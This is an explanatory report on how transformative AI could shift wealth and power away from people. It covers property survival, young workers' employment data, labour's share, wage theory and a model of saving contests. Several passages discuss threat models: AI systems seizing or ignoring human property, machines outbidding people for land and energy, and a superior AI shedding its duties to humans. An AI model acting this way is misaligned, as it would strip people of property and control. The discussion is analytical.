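Owners could also lose their position even if nobody took their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares people living off their capital in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, so they should have been able to buy the new economy. But most of the growth came from factories and railways, and much of the new wealth went to newcomers.

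Suppose a family owns $1 million of houses and farmland in a small country whose total wealth is $1 billion. Nobody taxes or robs the family. Its property keeps its value after inflation, and the family spends the rent. New kinds of capital raise the country's total wealth by 10% a year. After 30 years the total is about $17.4 billion and the family still has $1 million, so its share has fallen from 0.1% to less than 0.006%. The family can live as well as before, unless it wants something that richer people are also bidding for.

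Millidge argues that investors can't diversify widely enough to protect themselves. Index funds miss many of the fastest-growing young firms, and those firms often need little outside money. Founders and managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do. When the managers are AI systems that think faster than any investor, he expects shareholders to lose control well before they lose their shares.

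He adds that even a small leak of new wealth to outsiders will eventually dilute the original owners. Say they begin with everything and reinvest all their gains, but each time the economy doubles a fraction ℓ of the new wealth their capital creates goes to newcomers, who keep all the growth on what they have. After n doublings the original owners' share is

(1 − ℓ/2)^n

With a leak of 1%, owners still hold 95% of the economy after ten doublings, when it is about a thousand times larger. Their share would take 138 doublings to fall to half, which is more growth than anyone needs to plan for. With a leak of 50%, they hold less than 6% after ten doublings, although they are 58 times richer. Millidge thinks that owners have kept less than half of the new value in past upheavals. His conclusion depends on a leak of roughly that size, and the one in his illustration is too small to support it.

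British landowners also held on for longer than the comparison suggests. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester, and the Marquesses of Bute built the docks at Cardiff. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein's study of probate records, more than half of Britain's richest people were still landowners until about 1880, a century after the first big cotton mills. Families with coal or city land could take part in the new economy without being clever investors. The Dukes of Westminster are still among the richest people in the country because they own much of Mayfair and Belgravia. Families with only wheat fields suffered when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s, and inheritance taxes, which eventually reached 80%, further reduced landed fortunes.

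A saver's prospects depend heavily on the kind of asset they hold, and much of that comes down to luck. They also depend on who the newcomers are. In Britain the newcomers were other people, and the country as a whole kept the gains. Humanity as a whole loses ground only if AI systems can own property themselves, a possibility Mowshowitz raised against Trammell and Patel. Millidge would prevent this by not building independent AI systems that can trade, copy themselves and pursue long-term aims. Even without such a ban, he expects most people to live far better than they do now, in the way that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did.

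### Losing control without a seizure

The argument in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is broader than the other two because it doesn't depend on a war, a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because those systems run on their work and spending. Coffee reaches a shop because thousands of strangers earn money by getting it there and the customer has wages to pay for it. If AI replaces the workers, and later makes most of the purchasing decisions too, people will lose the influence they have without trying, which they have had in every economy so far.

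The argument distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of what happens, much as in Millidge's account. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Share prices wouldn't reveal this second danger. If a pension fund tripled in value while machines' demand for land and electricity made food five times as expensive, the pensioner could afford less food than before, even with every property right intact.

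The argument also casts doubt on whether one institution could rescue another. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they become more dependent on it just as it becomes less dependent on them. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that help them automate further.

The handover could begin while people are still working with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with other people who have AI assistants. If those assisted teams win while drifting away from their human members' values, important work could drift from human values too, even with a person still nominally responsible for it.

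This argument is stronger for companies than for governments. A firm that insists on slow human approval can go bankrupt in a year, and other firms learn from its failure. Countries rarely disappear, and conquest has been uncommon since 1945, so Borretti's comparison with natural selection fits them poorly. Governments have also kept some slow human decisions on purpose. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise puts neither side at much of a disadvantage while both keep it, but it has not been tested in a war between countries with advanced AI.

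### Would law and voters give way?

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, objects that law and democracy need not bend to whoever holds economic power. Jedlička (2026) offers academic support for this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complaining that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes matters worse and hardly any that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight, he argues, but the paper treats them as spectators of their own decline. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 over AI, among other things. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ, so the European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might take a different path from the United States.

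He is right that a smooth worldwide slide is unlikely. But the machine-breakers lost, and resistance to AI would have to succeed while governments still needed people. A country that restrained AI might also fall behind one that didn't, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI without international agreement would only delay the problem.

### Why machines might respect human property

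*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by the Substack writer Guive, last revised in January 2026, contains the best defence of lasting property. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property, and Alaskans couldn't stop them. Guive thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property. A group of AI systems that robbed humans would face the same problem, since each would wonder whether it was next. This deterrent could hold even if people did no useful work, because it depends on what the AI systems expect of one another. After the Bolsheviks abolished much private property in 1918, production collapsed and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

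It follows that people should let AI systems own property, so that the systems have something to lose. But Millidge wants to prevent this, because AI systems that respected a family's shares could still outgrow them.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. It also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how the human residents would take over, but few people would expect the mice to stay in control.

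People can read contracts and sue, which hens and mice can't, so comparing people to them goes too far. Still, there are many historical cases of selective theft. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land while protecting its own citizens' property. Guive points out that this made other tribes distrust American promises and so prolonged expensive wars. But it didn't scare white Americans away from investing. A society can evidently protect some people's property and not others' for a long time.

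Much then depends on whether the division between humans and machines becomes that line. Guive thinks total seizure is most likely when a much more powerful society arrives suddenly and shares no legal system with its victims, as in Tasmania, where British colonists killed or removed the native population. The British did not seize everything in India, where some royal families kept their lands until 1948. If AI systems develop gradually, in many varieties and inside organisations that also include humans, they would inherit human property law and might find it troublesome to replace. This protection fails if one system dominates all the others, or if the systems cooperate so well that they don't need property rules. Guive puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, but calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy.

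AI might also protect property because its makers trained it to. The seizure Borretti describes depends on the machines obeying whoever takes control of them. A system trained to obey the law could refuse an illegal order to transfer the shares, although it would presumably comply if a parliament had changed the law first. A system loyal to its owner might refuse in either case, and governments would have good reason to forbid that.

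Borretti doubts that any such training would last. He thinks a mind far superior to ours would come to see its duties to people as an affliction to cure. This assumes that the duties would feel foreign to it, as though its true aims lay elsewhere, and he gives no evidence for that. His deeper objection is that people would be at the mercy of their machines even if alignment worked perfectly. That is a serious loss of freedom, but it isn't a reason to think the dividends would stop.

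### How likely property has to be to survive

A saver doesn't need certainty. Let q be the chance that the savings still exist and count for something when the saver needs them, R the amount that one dollar grows to, and m the value of an extra dollar then compared with its value now. Saving one more dollar breaks even when q × R × m = 1, so the chance has to be at least

q = 1 ÷ (R × m)

Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as well off. With that assumption, these are the chances needed over ten years:

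| Living standard in ten years, without the extra savings | Return of 5% a year | Return of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 31% | 8% |
| Same as today's | 61% | 16% |
| Twice today's | not worth it | 32% |
| Ten times today's | not worth it | not worth it |

The living standard must be the one the saver expects in futures where property survives. In a generous democracy, the lower rows would apply, and saving more looks like poor value even if the savings are quite safe. A household whose money is in the old kinds of capital that Millidge expects to lag would also find it hard to reach the 20% column.

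In some futures, q is zero. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes one in which AI takes all physical capital and sets human incomes at whatever level it chooses, possibly zero. Welfare payments would then be no safer than shares, and savers could have benefited from their money only by spending it earlier.

For a person who fears losing a wage and having little else, saving makes sense unless the probability that Borretti is right is more than about two in three at an ordinary return, or more than nine in ten at a high one. Nothing in the history of seizures suggests odds that bad for small savers in an established democracy over ten years. Plans to stay rich for generations are much more exposed to seizure, because a 2% chance each year of losing everything leaves an 82% chance of still having the money after a decade, but a 13% chance after a century.

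## Young workers and wages in 2025 and 2026: is the shift from labour to capital under way?

How much people should prepare for losing their wages depends on whether and how soon that will happen. If employers are replacing people with AI, the first signs should appear among workers in their early twenties in jobs such as programming and customer service. AI already does many of the tasks in these jobs, and an employer can do without a beginner more easily than without someone who knows the business.

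### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later, follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. They compare how employment in these groups has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

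They find no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with keeping pace with the less exposed jobs, is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Nearly half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that one in five exposed jobs has disappeared. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, by the same calculation. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, but they used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole.

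Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people ask AI to do whole tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates offer, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used job postings to identify firms that had adopted AI. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), they found that these firms cut early-career hiring by 22%, beginning in 2023.

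### Why other studies find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect in Denmark. Their 2025 study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and it ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. This study and the payroll study could both be right, because the Danish one mainly covers people who already had jobs and so misses graduates whom nobody hires. Gimbel and colleagues found no clear disruption in the overall mix of American occupations in 2025. That doesn't contradict the payroll study either, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

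The choice of data also matters. The ADP sample contains few small firms and leaves out any that opened or closed during the period, and it has too many workers in exposed occupations. National surveys represent the country better but interview few people of any one age and occupation, and the gap in them is smaller. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the main monthly household survey up to September 2026 and does find a relative decline among the young. It measures that decline as the change in

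R = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

where each term is the logarithm of employment in that group. R falls if young people lose exposed jobs, but it also falls if they find more work elsewhere or if older workers gain exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers R without ever being unemployed. The decline therefore doesn't establish that fewer young people have work.

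Exposure to AI is hard to measure. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares eleven measures across 22 groups of occupations. The measures built from people's use of a particular AI product match the actual workforce poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reweighting the users to resemble the workforce shrinks the link between exposure and slower projected job growth by almost half. The 19% gap doesn't depend on such usage data, and it holds under several other measures of exposure. But the distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them is based on usage data, specifically records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do.

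Interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT was released, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while other critics blamed overhiring or remote work. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that prospects in these jobs were worsening before the chatbot's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused the early decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they add that interest rates affect hiring in general but poorly explain why beginners suffered most.

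Their answer on interest rates is good, but their answer on education is weaker. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, which could mean either that graduates are struggling for some other reason or that AI is harming graduates in particular. They also acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method after they improved their data. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but by less than the full 19%.

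Employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, up from 54,836 such cuts in all of 2025 (方, *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*, 2026). In October, though, they blamed AI for only 1,265. Some companies may also prefer to blame AI rather than admit that they hired too many people. Total employment is still growing. The United States added 165,000 jobs in October, and unemployment was 4.1% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Jobs Rose in October as Real Average Hourly Earnings Held Steady*, 2026).

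### Labour's share and real pay

Hiring fewer beginners doesn't necessarily move income from labour to capital, since a firm could spend the money on experienced staff. Labour's share of output in the national accounts is a more direct test. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of output in American business outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001. If workers still received 62% of the same output, their average pay would be about 18% higher.

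Most of that fall came too early for AI to have caused it. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the decline had been particularly steep over the past year. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he accepts that accounting changes explain part of it but thinks a downward trend remains after correcting for them. He therefore disagrees with the research that Imas mentioned, in which consistent accounting removes the fall altogether. Of the three possible causes Barr listed, only technology that reduces the need for workers requires machines to be doing people's jobs. The other two are industries with fewer competitors and weaker bargaining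 power.

Pay after inflation is roughly flat, falling by some measures and rising by another. Average hourly earnings fell by 0.7% in the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent* (2026), and the bureau's *Real average hourly earnings for all employees were unchanged in October* reports no change the following month. Chinn's *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3* (2026) shows that median weekly pay also fell, including for people with only a high school education. But hourly compensation, which includes benefits, bonuses and stock options, rose by 0.7% over the four quarters to the third quarter. Over the same period, output per hour rose by 2.4%, and non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%. So income is moving towards owners, as Trammell and Patel would expect, but these figures don't show how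 much of the shift is due to AI rather than the other causes on Barr's list.

### Investment that employs few people

AI could hold wages down even without replacing workers. In his October essay *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost everything else, especially housing and manufacturing. A data centre uses a huge amount of capital and employs very few people. The same money spent on a factory, an office building or a warehouse would have created many more jobs, so the shift reduces demand for labour. Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly and thinks they could conceivably fall after inflation, though he doesn't expect mass unemployment.

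His mechanism would work even if AI turned out to be useless, and it would weaken if companies stopped building data centres. It requires money, materials or workers to be scarce, because in a slump the new data centres would employ people who would otherwise be out of work. Conditions in late 2026 fit this fairly well, with low unemployment, inflation above the central bank's target and investors expecting interest rates to rise. Someone who fears this kind of wage loss has less reason to leave an occupation exposed to AI, since a builder may lose more from it than a programmer.

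Barr was more cautious in his speech at Yale on 12 November. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though AI might already be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He didn't predict serious short-term disruption, but he wanted the country to prepare for it. He thought the effect on inequality depended a lot on competition between AI companies. If AI becomes cheap and widely available, as the internet did, small businesses can use it to compete. If a few companies dominate, the gains go to their owners and labour's share keeps falling. Such competition would spread profits among more firms, but it wouldn't help workers whom cheap AI could replace.

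### How fast paid work is coming within reach

All of these figures describe an economy that was using older AI systems. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video production. The best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Payroll data that end in June 2026 can't show the effects of that model.

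A client may not give AI a project that it completes 41% of the time, because someone has to check the result and redo the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $100. Trying the AI first then costs $120. With a success rate of 2.5%, it avoids an average of $15 in freelancer fees, and with a success rate of 41.3% it avoids $248. Trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than 20% of the time, so demand for freelancers could drop quite suddenly after years in which AI made little difference. But the index covers only work that a person can deliver through a computer, and many jobs also involve meeting people, handling objects or taking responsibility.

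### Why wages could hold up

Automating most of a job can make the remaining part more valuable. If AI does a fraction a of the work and a person must do the rest, one person's output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

An engineer who leaves 80% of the work to AI can finish five times as many designs, and one who leaves 90% can finish ten times as many. If customers want that many more designs, engineers could earn much more. But if customers want only twice as many, most of the engineers will have to find other work. And once AI can do all of the work, employers will no longer need engineers at all. Wages could rise for years and then collapse, so high pay in an occupation exposed to AI doesn't prove that the occupation is safe.

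Comparative advantage could preserve some work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose a chip can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, or $200 an hour drafting four contracts that sell for $50 each, while a paralegal can draft one contract an hour. If chips are scarce, the chip's owner will use it to design drugs and leave the contracts to the paralegal, who can charge almost $50 an hour.

This argument fails when chips are no longer scarce. Once companies have so many chips that using one for another hour of drug design is worth very little, they will use chips for contracts too. If a chip costs $4 an hour to build and run, competition drives the price of a contract, and the paralegal's hourly wage, down to $1. Some writers who use this argument assume that AI will always have something much more valuable to do, which requires a lasting shortage of computing power.

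The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), studies what happens when that shortage eases. He distinguishes work that is essential for growth from work that isn't, such as perhaps some hospitality or live performance. Machines eventually do all the essential work, and people may keep some of the rest. A person's wage becomes the value of the computing power that would be needed to do the same work. In the simplest version,

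output = A × (Q + N × h)

wage = A × h

labour share = N × h ÷ (Q + N × h)

where Q is the number of chips, N the number of workers, h the number of chips that could replace one worker, and A what each chip produces. With 200 million workers and h at one quarter, the workforce is equivalent to 50 million chips. If there are also 50 million real chips, workers receive half of all income. If there are 5 billion, the economy is about 50 times larger and workers receive 1% of it, but the wage is exactly the same. Labour's share can vanish without wages collapsing because the economy grows around the workers.

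The paralegal's $1 wage is consistent with Restrepo's argument, because he measures wages by what they can buy, and machines that make contracts cheap would make many other things cheap as well. People could also ignore the machines and keep producing for one another as they do now, which puts a floor under what workers earn as a group. But they couldn't do that if machines outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Horses had no such option either, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1915 to roughly 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars made them worth less than their feed. The floor also applies only to the average, so a surgeon could lose most of a high wage while a cleaner gained.

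### What happened to the handloom weavers

England's cotton weavers went through a boom and a collapse of this kind. In the late 18th century, machines made spinning much faster, and mills had plenty of yarn and too few people to weave it. Weavers therefore earned good money. But the basic trade was quick to learn, and many people took it up. By 1820 there were about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers, roughly three times as many as in 1795.

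In Bolton a handloom weaver earned about 25 shillings a week in the early 1800s, about 9 shillings by 1820 and less than 6 by 1830. Food prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so living standards fell less than wages, though still severely. Much of the drop in wages came before power looms were common. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 of them, or one for every 17 handloom weavers. Too many people had entered the trade, and after 1815 they were also competing with returning soldiers. Low wages then kept handlooms in use, because manufacturers had less reason to buy machines when people would work for so little. By 1850 there were about 250,000 power looms and only some 43,000 handloom weavers.

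Weaving was far from fully automated. The new factories needed workers, but their owners preferred women and teenagers, and many older men stayed at their looms. Britain as a whole became richer, but ordinary wages took decades to follow. A person can therefore lose most of a working life's income in a transition that economists later describe as a success. The weavers' experience is also a warning to anyone planning to retrain for a job AI can't yet do, because if millions of office workers become electricians, electricians' wages could fall long before robots can wire a house.

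### What a career choice buys

The cost of staying too long in the wrong job depends heavily on how the job ends. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank. Even five or six years later, they earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

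Workers lose much less when their occupation shrinks gradually. Edin and colleagues followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found that those whose occupations unexpectedly shrank lost only 2% to 5% of their total earnings over the period, although the lowest paid in each occupation lost more. When an occupation shrinks slowly, some people retire and others leave when they find something better, whereas a mass layoff forces everyone to look for work at once. Leaving early also means losing pay, since Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that five years' experience in an occupation raises pay by 12% to 20%. A 45-year-old accountant who quits now is certain to lose that extra pay, while the loss of earnings she hopes to avoid may never come.

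People who haven't yet chosen an occupation have less to give up. Feigenbaum and Gross studied American telephone operators, most of them young women, whose work AT&T mechanised between the world wars. Ten years later, former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or not working at all. But the next generation of young women was as likely to be employed as before, because jobs such as secretary and waitress were growing. Today, by contrast, experienced workers seem to be keeping their jobs while beginners fail to get them. Beginners can still look for other work, but those who never get a first job as a programmer miss the practical experience that has so far protected older programmers.

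Retraining sometimes pays well. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for a particular industry, and found that earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. Some of those programmes taught entry-level computer work, which might be a poor choice now. Hyman (2018) compared displaced workers whose admission to a federal programme depended on which official handled their case. Those admitted earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

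A course therefore has to pay for itself before either its skills go stale or a machine takes the job. The time it needs is

years to break even = total cost ÷ extra pay per year

A course that costs $40,000, including lost wages, and adds $10,000 a year to earnings breaks even after four years of work. One that costs $150,000 and adds $20,000 a year takes seven and a half. If the jobs they lead to disappear after six years, the student who took the cheaper course is $20,000 ahead and the other is $30,000 behind, though the expensive course would have been the better choice over a thirty-year career. Uncertainty about how long a job will last therefore favours short courses and skills that are useful in several occupations, but it is a poor reason to give up a degree that pays for itself soon after graduation.

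Whether retraining works also affects everyone else. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that can move between low-skilled and high-skilled work. In his pessimistic case, automation makes it harder to move up and a few people own most of the new machines, so average consumption falls. If automation instead makes it easier to move up, with his other assumptions unchanged, consumption and output rise substantially. He places the United States near the boundary between his good and bad cases, but he relies on rough indicators and chose the key assumption about skills without direct evidence.

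Under full automation, the extra wage eventually disappears or shrinks to what a machine would cost, and a person who had a good career is left mostly with what they saved from it. In the example above, that is $20,000 before living costs. According to Barr, 31% of Americans in a 2025 Federal Reserve survey didn't have the cash for an emergency costing $500 or more. For them, a few years of higher pay might only build up that reserve.

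## Saving more before AI takes over work: a model in which everyone does the same

Anyone who expects to lose their wage has a reason to save while they still earn one. If the income from AI goes to whoever owns the most, everyone else has the same reason, but they can't all end up with a larger share. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Caleb Maresca (2025) models what happens when every household saves to try to get a larger share.

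### A contest for a fixed amount of AI labour

In the model, AI may one day replace all human workers at once. Nobody knows when this will happen, but everyone agrees on how likely it is in each year. From that day, productivity grows by 30% a year instead of 1.8%, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI doing their jobs. Each household's share of that AI labour depends on its wealth on that day and never changes afterwards.

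Let k be a household's capital on the day AI arrives and K the average. If every household used to supply one unit of labour, it now controls

AI labour = (k ÷ K)^λ ÷ average of (k ÷ K)^λ across all households

The exponent λ sets how strongly the amount of AI labour a household gets depends on its wealth. When λ is 0, every household gets one unit of AI labour, as if the government had given each one an AI worker to replace the household's own labour. When λ is 1, AI labour is proportional to wealth. When λ is 4, a household twice as rich as another gets 16 times as much.

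Suppose λ = 1 and every household has $100,000. One household cuts its spending and reaches $110,000. With millions of households, the average hardly changes, so this household gets 1.1 units of AI labour, 10% more than the rest. But if every household saves the extra $10,000, each gets 110,000 ÷ 110,000 = 1 unit, the same as if none of them had. They own more machines, but each machine earns less because there are more of them. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

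Each household still has a reason to save. If everyone else has $110,000 and it has $100,000, it gets 0.91 units of AI labour instead of 1. The extra $10,000 is worth about a tenth of a unit, whether or not the others save it too. Households could all save less only if they agreed to, or if a government shared out AI labour by some other rule.

### Why interest rates rise although everyone saves

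Households in Maresca's model begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. Without the contest, they would instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later.

He ran the model with two forecasts of AI's arrival, one based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. These are the interest rates in the first year:

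| Weight on wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from having a contest, and making wealth count for more adds little. The Metaculus forecast puts more probability on the next few years, so it affects one-year loans more.

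Saving usually pushes interest rates down, because more people have money to lend. In the model the return on machines does fall as households buy more of them. But only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Someone who lends money gives up the capital they could have bought with it, and wants compensation for the lost share. Roughly,

interest rate = return on capital + (chance that AI arrives next year × value of the AI labour that one more dollar of capital would bring)

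Suppose machines return 2% a year, AI has a 2% chance of arriving next year, and an extra dollar of capital would then bring AI labour worth $4. The interest rate is 2% + (2% × 4) = 10%. At any lower rate, households would want to borrow without limit to buy machines.

No household in the model earns this 10%. The households are identical, so they never lend to one another, and the interest rate is the rate at which none of them would want to lend or borrow. Their savings earn the falling return on machines, plus a chance of more AI labour. So the 9.85% and 16.34% are not estimates of what a savings account would pay.

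### What changes with real households

American households start with unequal wealth. If the $13.5 trillion a year that Americans now earn in wages went instead to households in proportion to their current net worth, each dollar of net worth would bring in about 7.3 cents a year. The average household in the poorer half, with $63,000, would get about $4,600 a year, and the average household in the top 1% would get about $3.2 million. Saving an extra $10,000 would add about $730 a year. These figures assume λ = 1. With a higher λ, the same $10,000 would add far more to a rich household's income than to a poor one's.

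If these payments grew by 30% a year, as productivity does in the model, a household's $4,600 would take about nine years to reach its former income of $50,000. The household would need its savings mainly for those years.

Households' efforts cancel out because the stock of AI labour is fixed in the model. In reality, companies can build more chips, so extra saving by everyone would pay for more AI workers, which somebody would own. Maresca fixed the stock to separate the effects of redistribution from those of growth, and leaves the more realistic version to later research. He also assumes the sharing rule without modelling the markets or politics that would produce it. Voters could in principle choose a λ of 0, or even a negative one that favoured the poor.

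He admits that the saving rates are extreme. A family that spends most of its income on rent and food can't save 80% of it, and most families probably don't share the expectations of amateur and professional AI forecasters.

### Can someone gain by acting first?

The forecasts in the model are now old, and newer ones differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly brought its dates closer this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's November update, all the forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

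The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in June. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median "superforecaster" said 2047. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower task, which explains part of the gap. But beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard as the institute's milestone, so the two groups do disagree by about twenty years. The institute polled its panel in April and May, and some members may have changed their minds since, as the AI Futures Project did. Neither group forecast when robots would take over physical work such as plumbing, which Maresca's model also requires.

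When people disagree about what is coming, some can start saving before others. That opportunity doesn't exist in the model, where everyone starts at the same moment. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the two-year Treasury yield at 4.86% in early December, before subtracting inflation. Because that is so far below Maresca's figures, a contest like his has hardly begun, if it is coming at all.

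Someone who saves an extra $10,000 a year for five years at 5% has about $55,000. At 7 cents on the dollar, that would bring in roughly $4,000 a year of AI income. If everyone else then rushed to save and total wealth rose by 10%, the $4,000 would shrink to about $3,600. Latecomers would dilute the early saver's gain but wouldn't cancel it. (Someone who buys early may also pay less for the same assets, if they pick assets that latecomers want.)

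Time is the bigger obstacle. If the AI Futures Project is right, a person may have only a year or two to save, and two years of saving at the same pace would produce an income of about $1,500 a year. If the institute's panel is right, there is plenty of time, but other people would also have time to save. The early saver might live on less for two decades, though the money would still pay for an ordinary retirement.

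### Expected plenty and expected death

If people were not competing over ownership, the prospect of powerful AI could make them save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this would happen whether people expected AI to make them much richer or to kill them, because either way they would have little or no reason to go without today. People would want to borrow more and lend less, which would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

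A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + g ÷ e

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the reward people want for waiting, g is the growth of spending, and e measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and e at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ, so a 5% chance each year adds about five percentage points to r.

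Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters. When forecasters expected faster growth, real rates were higher. This evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, since no country has grown by 30% a year for long.

Expecting plenty doesn't always give people a reason to save less, though the exceptions don't apply to expecting extinction. If AI raises average growth but also makes the future much less certain, people may save more as a precaution. People who care only about keeping up with their neighbours have just as much reason to save if a boom lifts everyone equally. New products can also give people a reason to save. The economics writer Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), gives the example of television, which became better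 as well as cheaper. If a dollar will buy much better things in ten years, it makes sense to keep more dollars until then.

### What interest rates suggest now

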